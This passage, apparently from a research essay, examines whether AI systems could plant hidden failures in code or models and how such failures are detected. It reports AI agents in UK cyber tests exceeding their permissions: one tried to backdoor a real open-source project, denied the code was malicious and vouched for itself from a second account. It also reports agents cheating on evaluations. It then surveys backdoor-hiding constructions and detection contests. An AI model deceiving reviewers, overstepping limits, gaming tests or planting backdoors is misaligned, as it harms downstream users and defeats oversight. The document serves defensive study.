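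This is poor evidence of sabotage, although it looks like a generator with a trigger. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for disfavoured groups, and suggested a side effect instead. Chinese rules require AI systems to follow official values, and a model that learns to react badly to certain names in political conversation may carry some of that reaction into its code. The headline figure may also be inflated, since CrowdStrike tried many contexts and the largest of many measured differences is usually partly due to chance. Even with no sensitive words, nearly a fifth of the code was unsafe, so a customer in Tibet couldn't tell from one bad program whether the word "Tibet" had contributed.

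Whatever the cause, the vulnerabilities were in the code from the beginning. A competent security review could have found them without knowing about any trigger.

### Harmful code that nobody asked for

The clearest evidence of what AI systems do unasked comes from tests that went wrong. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI had seven models make a total of 122 attempts to break into simulated company networks. It gave the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the attempts. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricts to cybersecurity work, took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

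Most of the 19 actions belonged to a few related chains of events, largely the work of one Mythos 5 agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes the most serious chain in detail. The agent searched the internet for anything connected with its exercise and found a real software project whose name happened to match a keyword. It wrongly concluded that a poisoned update to this project would reach a machine inside the exercise, then spent 34 hours trying to get the project to accept malicious code.

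The agent hid malicious code in a change that also fixed a real bug. It added a check to keep this code from running in the automated tests that software projects use on proposed changes. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, replaced the code with a new version, and posted from a second account to vouch for its own work. The project's maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of harm.

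This is the closest known case to the pump program. An AI system wrote code designed to behave well in a trial and do harm after acceptance, and nobody had told it to target that project or to deceive anyone. A person caught it by reading the change. If the maintainer had relied on the automated tests alone, the code could have reached everyone who worked on the project or later downloaded the software.

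It also differs from the pump program because the agent's task was to attack something, so harmful code was part of the job, and because the agent sabotaged strangers who hadn't ordered anything from it. In Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. The exercise was deliberately hard, and some faults in the set-up led agents to believe it had no legitimate solution. The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters.

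AISI was also unsure what the agent believed. At one point the agent's written reasoning concluded that the website it was using was probably real, but it seems to have decided anyway that the developers were part of the exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes AISI as calling the picture so far "mixed". An agent that believes its victims are part of a test is still dangerous, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of a willingness to harm real people.

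AISI then ran a simulation that touched no real systems, again with the filters off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Some of Astra's attacks delivered malicious code to open-source projects, and in some it used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out everything except a list of local targets, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside the list.

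Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably didn't come from a person. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. These percentages also don't carry over to ordinary programming work, where the filters are on and nobody has asked for an attack.

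Cheating is milder than sabotage and much more common. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in every one of its evaluations of hacking ability. Such cheating is closer to the behaviour of Ofria's digital organisms than to sabotage, because it appears aimed at the score and not at what happens afterwards. But a generator that passes the water company's trial by any available route may still deliver a program that works only on the rig.

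### Why the lack of known cases proves little

None of these reports describes an AI system that hid a failure in work its user had ordered and then got the work accepted, or one that planted a time bomb unasked. The malicious part of Mythos 5's code depended on where the code was running, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it waited for a date or a certain amount of use.

If an AI system had successfully built such an artifact, though, nobody would know yet. If people notice one in twenty of these artifacts before it fails, then with 58 in use, there would still be about a 5% chance that nobody had noticed any. The true chance of noticing one could be higher or lower.

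Too little time may also have passed for such failures to appear. Claude Opus 4.5, which found the idea behind Lazarus, was released in November 2025. A generator of about that ability could have designed an artifact to work normally through 2026 and fail in 2028.

The absence of cases is evidence against clumsy or frequent sabotage, because programmers read much of the code that AI writes, and a single reader stopped Mythos 5. Evaluators can also examine how the generator behaved while it worked, since its written reasoning may contain a plan that isn't visible in the finished artifact. AISI has reviewed about 40,000 records of its earlier tests. A company that receives only the finished program has no such records to review.

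## What has been proved about hiding and finding planted failures

Known cases are poor evidence of how many planted failures people miss, but researchers have proved some results about whether anyone could find them. These results depend heavily on the kind of artifact and who chooses the trigger, and also on how we define finding as harder than hiding.

The claim that planted failures are easier to hide than to find could mean that finding them takes more computation, as when a designer makes a cheat code too long for testers to try every possibility. It could also mean that the designer knows something testers don't, since a tester who learns the code needs only one test. Or it could mean that designers would usually beat testers with the same budget and skill.

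Nearly all the proofs are about how much computation a task takes. They call a method *efficient* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the cube. On a 100-bit problem, a method that takes the cube of the size needs a million steps, while one whose steps double with every bit needs about a million trillion trillion.

### A signature as a trigger

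Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank tests the model on applications it held back, and the model does well. But the company can make the model approve any application it would otherwise refuse by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this as a service.

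Anyone can add such a mechanism to any model of this kind by using a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company would do the following:

1. Treat one part of each application as a message and the remaining digits as a possible signature on it.
2. Add a component to the model that checks the signature.
3. Leave the honest model's answer alone if the signature is invalid, as it will be in practically every ordinary application.
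4. Let the added component decide the answer if the signature is valid.

Without the key, no efficient method can find even one application that the altered model treats differently from the original. This holds even if the bank chooses its own tests and compares the answers with those of the original model. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

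A signature protects the trigger better than a hash does. A hash hides a single code, which anyone who sees it in use can copy. With a signature scheme, each message needs its own signature, so seeing a hundred doctored applications wouldn't help the bank's staff make another.

Further training may not remove the mechanism either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights exactly as they were. (A bank that tried this would presumably notice that its training had no effect.)

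However, the method does not hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes the check as easy to discover by white-box inspection. The inputs must also be large enough to hold a signature. A common kind of signature takes 512 bits, but one reading from each of two gauges carries only about 20 bits if each gauge has a thousand possible values. The pump program could collect the bits from a long series of readings, but then someone would have to control the gauges.

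### Failures that inspection can't find

It is much harder to prove that a planted failure would escape white-box inspection, because the inspector can read every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the inspector can also read the training data.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for a training method called Random Fourier Features. The network's first layer multiplies the inputs by random weights and takes cosines of the results. Only the second layer learns from data, by finding a weight for each cosine. The sign of the weighted sum is the network's answer.

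A dishonest company can follow this method exactly, on the right data, and corrupt only the random numbers. It picks a secret list of numbers, then chooses first-layer weights so that adding this list to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The weighted sum then changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

To an inspector who doesn't know the list, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. Efficiently telling them apart from random numbers would require solving a problem about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have based new encryption on this problem because they think even quantum computers can't solve it. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another simple network. That result relies on the difficulty of finding a group of points all connected to one another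 in an otherwise random graph.

The bank could respond by supplying the random numbers itself and demanding a mathematical proof that the company had used them. But producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. The proof also helps only if the bank already knows how the training should be done and needs only someone else's computers to run it.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The weights of a trained language model don't follow any known distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

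The planted failure is also less useful to its designer than it seems. Anyone who sees a doctored input beside the original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that in the lattice-based version, people without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the model even better than the designer's.

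Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a failure that does give its designer an advantage, in networks with any number of layers. They need three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed set of random weights that compresses the input into fewer numbers.
- The later layers never stretch or shrink differences by very much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

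The designer plants a secret list z in the first layer. Adding z to any input gives a different input that the network treats as almost identical to the original. In a demonstration, the network placed a doctored picture of an ankle boot much closer to the original than it placed another picture of an ankle boot. A designer could use such pairs to cause false alarms or prevent real ones.

If the first layer compresses the input enough, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly do better than guess whether a network was altered. Such an inspector could search for z, but the search would succeed on honest networks too, because every network that meets the conditions has pairs of inputs like this. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find these pairs, but the designer of the altered network knows some of them. This knowledge isn't in the network,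 so an inspector who looks for something wrong with the network won't find it.

Other work from 2026 deals with models closer to those in use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* both concern already-trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues say that work of this kind is more practical than theirs but has weaker guarantees, some based on experiments. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also describes an earlier method for the networks behind language models. That method plants a failure that no efficient search can trigger, even with white-box access, but it doesn't fully hide that somebody has altered the model.

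### A game between an attacker and a defender

Even if nobody can tell whether an artifact contains a planted failure, it may be possible to tell whether a particular input sets one off. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The artifact is a function that answers yes or no, such as whether to close a valve, and has no memory of earlier inputs. The game has five steps:

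1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from an agreed class of functions.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*.
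5. The defender, who has white-box access to the function and can draw more inputs, accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting the honest function or rejecting the altered one, so guessing wins half the time.

How much better the defender can do depends on the *VC dimension* of the class, a measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Suppose every function in the class has the form "close the valve if the pressure is above c", for some value of c. For a single reading, the class can produce either answer. But for two different readings, no function returns yes for the lower and no for the higher, so the VC dimension is 1. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of weights, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive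 alignment*.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender trains a new function on random inputs labeled by the suspect function, then uses it to predict the answer to the input in question. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and rejects the input in question if the majority of the predictions disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

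Each training set needs many more inputs than the VC dimension, so that the new function is learned well, but far fewer than 1/ε, so that the set probably contains no input on which f and f* disagree. If the VC dimension is a million and ε is one in a billion, the defender can use sets of 200 million inputs. At least 80% of these sets would contain no input on which f and f* disagree, and by the steps of the proof the defender would win about 98.5% of games.

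If ε is larger, the attacker can exploit the flexibility of the class. Suppose the VC dimension is a thousand. The attacker finds a thousand inputs for which the class allows every pattern of answers, makes them equally likely, and chooses the honest answers at random. If the attacker then changes the answer to one input, ε is one in a thousand, and the defender can learn nothing about the changed answer from the other 999.

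A rarer trigger is therefore less likely to be found in ordinary trials, but it puts the designer at a disadvantage in this game. A 64-bit cheat code has such a small ε that the vote should work even for a network with a trillion weights, given unlimited computing power.

The prediction method in this proof takes exponential time, which makes it impractical for real defenders with limited computing power. But some classes are *efficiently PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct"), which means that an efficient method can learn any function in the class from random examples, and the result is very probably right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can use this learning method in the vote, so every such class also has an efficient defence if ε is small enough.

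### Circuits that nobody can defend

The result is the opposite for circuits made of simple logic gates. If the number of gates can grow as any fixed power of the input size, such circuits can compute practically anything that a computer can compute efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against all of them.

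An indistinguishability obfuscator is an efficient program that rewrites a circuit without changing what it computes. If two circuits of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten circuit came from.

In the proof, the honest function f uses a secret key to compute answers that look random. After the trigger x* is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" copy of the key, which works for every other input and reveals nothing about the right answer for x*. The altered function f* uses the punctured key for all other inputs and returns a stored wrong answer for x*. The attacker obfuscates both functions.

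The defender can't efficiently distinguish f from f*, even while holding the one input on which they disagree. The proof uses an intermediate program that contains the punctured key but stores the right answer for that input. This program does exactly what f does, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It differs from f* only in the stored answer, and the punctured key doesn't help the defender tell which answer is right, so the defender can't efficiently distinguish it from f* either.

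The defender could use the original key to compute the right answer to x* and compare it with the model's answer. The Alignment Research Center sees this as a reason to hope that records of how a model was trained could help people detect hidden behaviour, even when they can't interpret the model. A company could ask an AI system for similar records of how it designed an artifact, but a hostile system might falsify them.

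Cryptographers have shown how to build an indistinguishability obfuscator from well-studied assumptions, but it is far too inefficient to use. Other researchers have combined indistinguishability obfuscation with neural networks to plant failures that white-box inspection can't find. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even the honest networks in that work have to contain obfuscated circuits, or the altered ones would stand out.

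### Small decision trees

Some artifacts, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a *leaf*, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that comes after 20 checks receives about one input in a million.

An attacker who changes a tree's answer on very few inputs has to use many questions to single out the trigger. If the honest and altered trees have at most a thousand leaves each and may disagree on no more than about one input in a trillion, the trigger must reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in one of them. The trigger is a random input, so it has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching such a leaf in the honest tree. The defender can therefore count the questions on the given input's path through the suspect tree and reject if there are 20 or more. This wins at least 99.9% of the time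 and takes no longer than running the tree once.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how the artifact reached its answer instead of learning a replacement. They would like to find such defences for other artifacts, but their example of two logical formulas that disagree on a single input makes this look difficult. An attacker can write the altered formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. An engineer looking for parts that are almost never active during trials wouldn't find any. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for formulas in general.

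### When the generator chooses the trigger

These defences apply at run time, when the defender must decide whether to trust the artifact's answer to a given input. For the water company, this would mean checking each set of readings before the pump program acts on them, which is different from deciding whether to accept the program.

The guarantees also require a random trigger. A hostile generator would choose its own, and could choose a case where the right behaviour is an exception. Suppose the honest pump program shuts the valves for only one pair of gauge readings, because that pair means the main is about to burst. The generator delivers a program that never shuts them. When that pair comes up, the defender trains new programs on the suspect program's answers to other readings. The new programs all keep the valves open, as the suspect program does, so the defender accepts.

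With a random trigger, the attacker could hardly ever do this, because a random pair of readings is almost never the exceptional one. Christiano and colleagues give a similar example in which the attacker learns the trigger before choosing the honest function. The defender still can't do better than random guessing, even though the VC dimension is only 1.

The vote may still work against some chosen triggers, but the theorem no longer provides any guarantee. For example, if a generator made the program do something strange where most programs would do nothing, retraining might well reveal it.

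Christiano and colleagues were interested in the game as a model of AI systems that learn to behave well in training and badly later, and they acknowledge that the random trigger is unrealistic for these systems too. The Alignment Research Center adds that new models trained in a similar way could acquire the same bad behaviour. It suggests changing the game so that the attacker can choose the trigger but either has limited computing power or must show the defender the computation that produced the altered function.

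### Removing a failure without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that someone could remove a planted failure without detecting it, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, starting again from zero when it reaches n. The program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this a few hundred times with new values of u, the most common result is almost certainly right. The program might have a planted failure for this x and y, but the user practically never asks it to add them directly.

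Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to models whose right answers are close to a linear function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Suppose the right pump speed is such a function of the gauge readings, and the engineers want the speed for a set of readings that might be a trigger. They choose two other sets that lie on a straight line with it and that each look like a random draw on their own, so the program is probably right about both. The engineers extend the line through the two speeds to estimate the third, repeat this with other pairs, and take the median of the estimates.

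An older method averages the model's answers over inputs close to the one in question. It fails if the designer has corrupted all of those nearby inputs. They could be such a small share of all inputs that ordinary trials wouldn't reveal the errors.

In this work, unlike in the game, the attacker can choose the input. The only security assumption is that the attacker doesn't control the right answers. The model must also be accurate on most inputs, which the buyer can check with random trials unless the model can distinguish trials from real use.

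Each estimate is less accurate than the model's own answers. For a linear function of ten readings, the basic guarantee is an estimate within 1% if the model is within 0.005% on most inputs. The method also has to take less computation than training a clean model from scratch, or there would be no reason to use the suspect one. Goldwasser and colleagues have versions for functions close to polynomials and for a class that includes shallow decision trees, but they call their results preliminary evidence that the idea could work on real models.

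### Which artifacts favour which side

Designers have the advantage with artifacts that take long inputs, depend on random numbers that the buyer can't check, or are unreadable even when no failure has been planted in them. A large trained model can have all three properties. Testers have the advantage if they could learn the artifact's behaviour from examples or if the right answers follow a simple rule, but buyers have the least need of an AI designer for these artifacts.

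Extra computing power can help the attacker or the defender, depending on the task. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies inputs that make honestly trained models fail. One side has a budget of S and the other has less than roughly the square root of S, such as a trillion operations against a million. The paper proves that, for every classification task that is easy enough to learn, the larger budget is enough for an attack that fools every defender with the smaller budget, or for a defence that withstands every attacker with the smaller budget. It also constructs tasks with many valid answers for which a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input can beat any model fixed beforehand. These results aren't about planted failures, but they are another reason to think that checking at run time can achieve things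 that inspection before acceptance can't.

All these impossibility proofs are about the worst case. No efficient defender can handle every circuit, but most circuits could still be easy to defend. In the same way, nobody knows an efficient way to factor every large number, but half of all whole numbers are even and so have two as an obvious factor. The proofs also describe what happens as problems grow, so they don't establish how much computation it takes to check one particular program of forty thousand lines.

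A hostile generator can choose hard cases on purpose, as people do when they make encryption keys from large primes. But a pump program that had been through an obfuscator would be enormous, slow and unlike anything an engineer would write, and the water company could refuse it for that reason alone. The company would find it harder to apply that rule to a trained neural network because, as the Alignment Research Center points out, most trained networks are already largely obfuscated to the people who try to understand them.

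## What contests between hiding and finding faults have shown

Researchers have run contests in which one side hides a failure and the other looks for it. These contests are a more direct way to study how often a competent engineer would find an ordinary planted failure, which can't be learned from worst-case proofs. The searchers often do well, but the results depend heavily on what they had to work with and on who chose where to hide the failures.

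### Looking for circuits that hardly do anything

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification), a tool in Waksman's thesis, measures each wire's influence without a trusted reference or a guess at the trigger. For each wire it estimates a *control value*, the share of possible input combinations in which changing that wire would change the output. In a two-input AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, each input wire has a control value of one half. The 64 extra wires on Waksman's malicious multiplexer have control values very close to zero.

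A trigger must be rare to go undetected in the trials, so some part of the chip usually compares many bits at once. FANCI flags such parts by their very low control values, and an engineer then reads them to see what they do.

*A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, by Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, describes a 2013 competition in which research groups from several continents tried to beat FANCI. The groups could invent their own chips, and they hid exactly one failure in each design. The searchers received the list of gates and usually the source code and a specification. They had about three days for all the designs and spent about an hour on each, reading what FANCI had flagged.

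They found every planted failure with a rare trigger. One was a 66-bit cheat code, which was easy to spot because it ended in a 66-input gate. But they missed most of the failures that were often active, including one that the chip's reset signal switched on. FANCI is designed not to flag these. Waksman and colleagues expect ordinary testing to catch them if testers pay attention to signals such as the reset and the clock.

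If FANCI and the trials both work, a designer will struggle to hide a fault behind a trigger. A rare trigger leaves a nearly unused circuit that FANCI can flag, and a frequent one is likely to go off during the trials. A fault that often causes harm can still get past both if the harm affects something nobody measures.

FANCI's developers searched the designs themselves and wrote the report, which gives no false-positive rate. The contest couldn't have produced one for whole designs, because every design contained a planted failure. Chips without planted failures also have rarely used circuits, such as those for handling unusual errors, and FANCI flags these too. The developers had expected some entrants to exploit this by surrounding the planted part with many harmless circuits that look just as suspicious. None did, but an AI generator could do it with little effort and could give each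 harmless circuit a believable purpose.

### Detectors and the circuits built to beat them

FANCI was a response to the defeat of an earlier detector, UCI. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues (2022) recount in *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* that UCI flagged circuits that stayed unused while engineers tested a design. Other researchers then built planted circuits that UCI missed, and FANCI could detect those. In 2014, the year the contest results appeared, a project called DeTrust built circuits that defeated both FANCI and another detector, VeriTrust.

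DeTrust spread each trigger over several stages and mixed it with circuits that the chip needed anyway. This probably worked because FANCI's analysis mostly stops at *flip-flops*, the small memory elements between stages. When FANCI measures each stage separately, a wire may look ordinary even if the whole chain almost never fires. FANCI's developers knew about this weakness. One contest team had filled its chip with flip-flops, and FANCI had trouble with that design, although a person could see from the gate list that something was wrong.

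A detector's score therefore mostly measures how well it catches planted failures that people had already thought of. Yasaei and colleagues compared how four older detectors would do on six hardware Trojans. Two of the detectors match a design against a library of known Trojans, which contained the first three of the six. A third checks for leaks of secret data, and the fourth tracks how information flows through the chip.

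| Trojan | Library matching (two detectors) | Leak checking | Information flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time bomb that leaks data | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Time bomb that blocks service | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Time bomb that degrades the chip | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Cheat code that leaks data | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Cheat code that blocks service | Missed | Missed | Caught |
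| Cheat code that degrades the chip | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Some of these entries rest on the detector developers' claims or assumptions rather than on tests, but the pattern is still informative. The library matchers caught exactly the Trojans in their libraries, and the leak checker caught exactly the leaks. None of the four detectors would have caught the last Trojan.

Yasaei and colleagues' own detector caught all six. It turns a design into a graph of how its signals depend on one another, then classifies the graph with a neural network. They trained the network on designs with and without Trojans, leaving out the circuit under test each time. The detector caught 97% of infected designs from their source code and 84% from their gate lists.

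About 8% of the source-code designs that the detector flagged were clean. There were 47 clean designs and 85 infected ones, so it wrongly flagged roughly 15% of the clean ones. If only one design in a hundred were infected, about 94% of the designs it flagged would be clean.

Yasaei and colleagues may be too generous in describing this as a test on unknown Trojans. They had enlarged their collection by copying some Trojans from one circuit into others, so leaving out a circuit didn't always leave out its Trojans.

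### Searching for the trigger

Testers can also try to set off the failure by choosing their inputs adaptively. *AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first finds the signals inside a chip that rarely change, since designers of hidden faults tend to build triggers from these. It then generates a batch of inputs and scores each one. An input scores well if it makes many of these signals take their rare values, or if it puts the chip in a state unlike those that earlier tests produced. The score also depends on how easily testers can control and observe each signal. The software keeps the best inputs and repeats the process with a new batch.

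Chen and colleagues planted 50 different Trojans, one at a time, in each of 12 circuits. AdaTest found all of them in nine circuits, at least 97.5% in two more, and 82% in the last. In one circuit, some triggers would occur about once in ten million random inputs, so 900 random inputs would have about one chance in 11,000 of setting off such a trigger. AdaTest found all the Trojans in that circuit with about 900 inputs. In another circuit, AdaTest found all the Trojans in 40 seconds, while an older method called MERO spent over five hours generating its tests and found half of them.

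AdaTest raises no false alarms, because it reports a Trojan only when the chip gives a wrong output. The testers must therefore know the right output for every input they try.

The planted triggers also suited AdaTest's method. Each was a combination of three rare signals, which is what AdaTest looks for. An input that produces two of the three scores better than one that produces none, so the search can approach the trigger step by step. If a designer hides the trigger behind a one-way hash, an almost correct input scores no better than any other, so the scores can't guide the search.

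Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *ATTRITION*, object that researchers usually place the Trojans for such tests at random, while a saboteur would look for the places where detection is least likely. The developers of all eight detectors they examined, including MERO, had tested them on randomly placed Trojans, and some had reported success rates above 90%.

Gohil and colleagues trained software by trial and error to place hardware Trojans that detectors would miss. The software had information about the type of detector but not about the test inputs. Its Trojans succeeded on average 47 times as often as random ones against the best detectors that look for wrong outputs, and 211 times as often against the best detectors that look for changes in physical measurements such as power use. If a detector misses 2% of randomly placed Trojans, a 47-fold increase would mean it misses 94%.

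### Comparing chips with their layouts

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 contest in which the searchers had a trusted reference. They compared four chips, from manufacturing generations of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with their layouts to find differences. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Thorben Moos, who had designed them, altered the layouts instead. The searchers didn't know what he had changed or where.

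They took several thousand electron-microscope images and compared them with the layouts, one standard cell at a time. They found 37 of the 40 changes. They also flagged about 500 of more than 1.5 million unaltered cells, or about one in 3,000. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can cover a whole row of cells.

Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the images and reported separate results for the 24 changes that swapped one cell for another. Their method compares the positions of *vias*, small vertical connections that appear as bright dots.

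| Generation | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The newer method did badly on the 65-nanometre images because it often mistook bright blemishes for vias. (Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduced false alarms in three of the four generations, but these figures show a reduction in only two.) Most of these false alarms are tolerable. Checking all 343 flagged cells at a minute each would take under six hours.

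However, the 2023 team had chosen its swaps at random. It found all six on the 90-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues used the same chip and images, but considered swaps between the ten pairs of cells that look most alike in that generation. One of the 2023 team's two techniques missed nearly all of these swaps.

### Looking near the trigger in a language model

A language model has no layout to compare it with, but another model can serve as a rough reference. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use this to look for planted behaviour without knowing either the trigger or the payload. The method has three steps:

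1. Take a public model that the auditor believes to be clean, called the anchor.
2. Train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary requests.
3. Give both models new requests and measure how much their internal activity differs.

The ordinary requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on requests that contain the trigger. They also differ on requests that merely resemble it, which makes the method practical because an auditor is far more likely to include one of those by chance.

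In the main example, the researchers trained a model to answer with a quote from the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. Just mentioning Harry Potter didn't trigger the quote. The auditors' test set had 518 groups of requests on many subjects, and the Harry Potter group ranked first by difference. Requests that gushed about other fictional series also ranked near the top. An auditor who saw both groups there could probably guess the trigger, even though neither had activated it.

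Haselhorst and colleagues tested their method on eight models with planted triggers, four of their own and four made by others. They scored each ranking by how near the top it put the groups related to the trigger, where 1 is perfect. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two Chinese models, and its ranking for one of them scored 0.22, compared with 0.16 for random order.

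The paper ranks the groups but doesn't report a false-positive rate. Some group always ranks first, even for a clean model, and an auditor may well find a plausible explanation for it. The paper treats a group as standing out if its score is in the top 5% expected by chance, but about 26 of the 518 groups would meet that threshold by chance alone. The researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, so a general set of requests might contain fewer useful clues.

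Triggers that aren't similar in meaning to other requests are even harder to find. An auditor might come across a request that resembles gushing about Harry Potter, but not one that resembles an arbitrary password. A different scanner, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, tries to make a model repeat the training examples that planted its trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of such examples when they tried it on their own model, though their method could strengthen those signs. They describe earlier work on auditing models for unknown hidden behaviour as feasible but laborious.

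They also tested a designer who knows about the method and trains the suspect model to keep its internal activity close to the anchor's. They conclude that this can't hide the trigger without weakening it. These are some of their results for the Harry Potter model, from the version of the attack that hid the trigger best:

| Pressure to match the anchor | Trigger works | Fires when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
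|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1st |
| Low | 48% | 8% | 31st |
| Medium | 31% | 4% | 22nd |
| High | 13% | 2% | 86th |

The conclusion is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because a designer who needs only one burst main could accept a trigger that works half the time, and an auditor who read the top ten groups would no longer see the clue. The misfires are a bigger problem for the designer, because ordinary tests might reveal them. Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary because they ran it on only one planted behaviour.

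### When there is no clean copy

The most accurate results came from searchers who had a reliable reference to compare with. The Bochum team had the original layouts, AdaTest's users need to know the correct outputs, and the detectors in the ATTRITION study that measure power use need a clean chip.

Yasaei and colleagues point out that such references are hard to get even for ordinary chips, because companies often buy parts of a design from outside suppliers. The supplier also provides the specification and source code, so the reference could contain a Trojan too. The water company would have the same problem if the generator that wrote its pump program also wrote the expected test results.

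A newly generated design usually has no trusted version to compare it with. Microscope images can show whether an AI-designed chip matches its layout, but a chip that matches perfectly would still contain any fault the generator had planted in the layout.

Engineers can sometimes use a rule in place of a reference. The water company may not know the best valve settings for every situation, but it knows that the outlet valves should never all be shut while the pumps run at full power. If its engineers could prove that the program always obeys this rule, they would rule out the burst main without finding the trigger. The proof would not show whether the program wears out the valves, just as the leak checker could not detect Trojans that degrade a chip. Such rules are most useful against harms that people can name in advance.

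An approximate reference can also help. For some of its suspects, the Haselhorst team used an anchor that only shared an ancestor with the suspect. But two honestly trained models can also differ, especially in which requests they refuse, and the team had no formal way to distinguish those differences from tampering. The anchors and suspects were all fairly small models, with seven to nine billion weights. An auditor might struggle to find an anchor that could imitate even the normal behaviour of a model much more capable than any trusted one.

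FANCI doesn't need a reference design because it looks for suspicious circuits in the design itself. But without a reference, an engineer has to decide whether each flagged circuit has a legitimate purpose, which is hardest when nobody fully understands the design.

### When the designer is more capable

In all these contests, people or fairly simple software did the hiding. A future AI system might draw on more knowledge of how to hide failures, and many of these attempts involved little effort. Moos chose cells at random, and most of the detectors that Gohil and colleagues studied had been tested only on random Trojans. A success rate from such a test is weak evidence of how a designer who chose carefully would fare.

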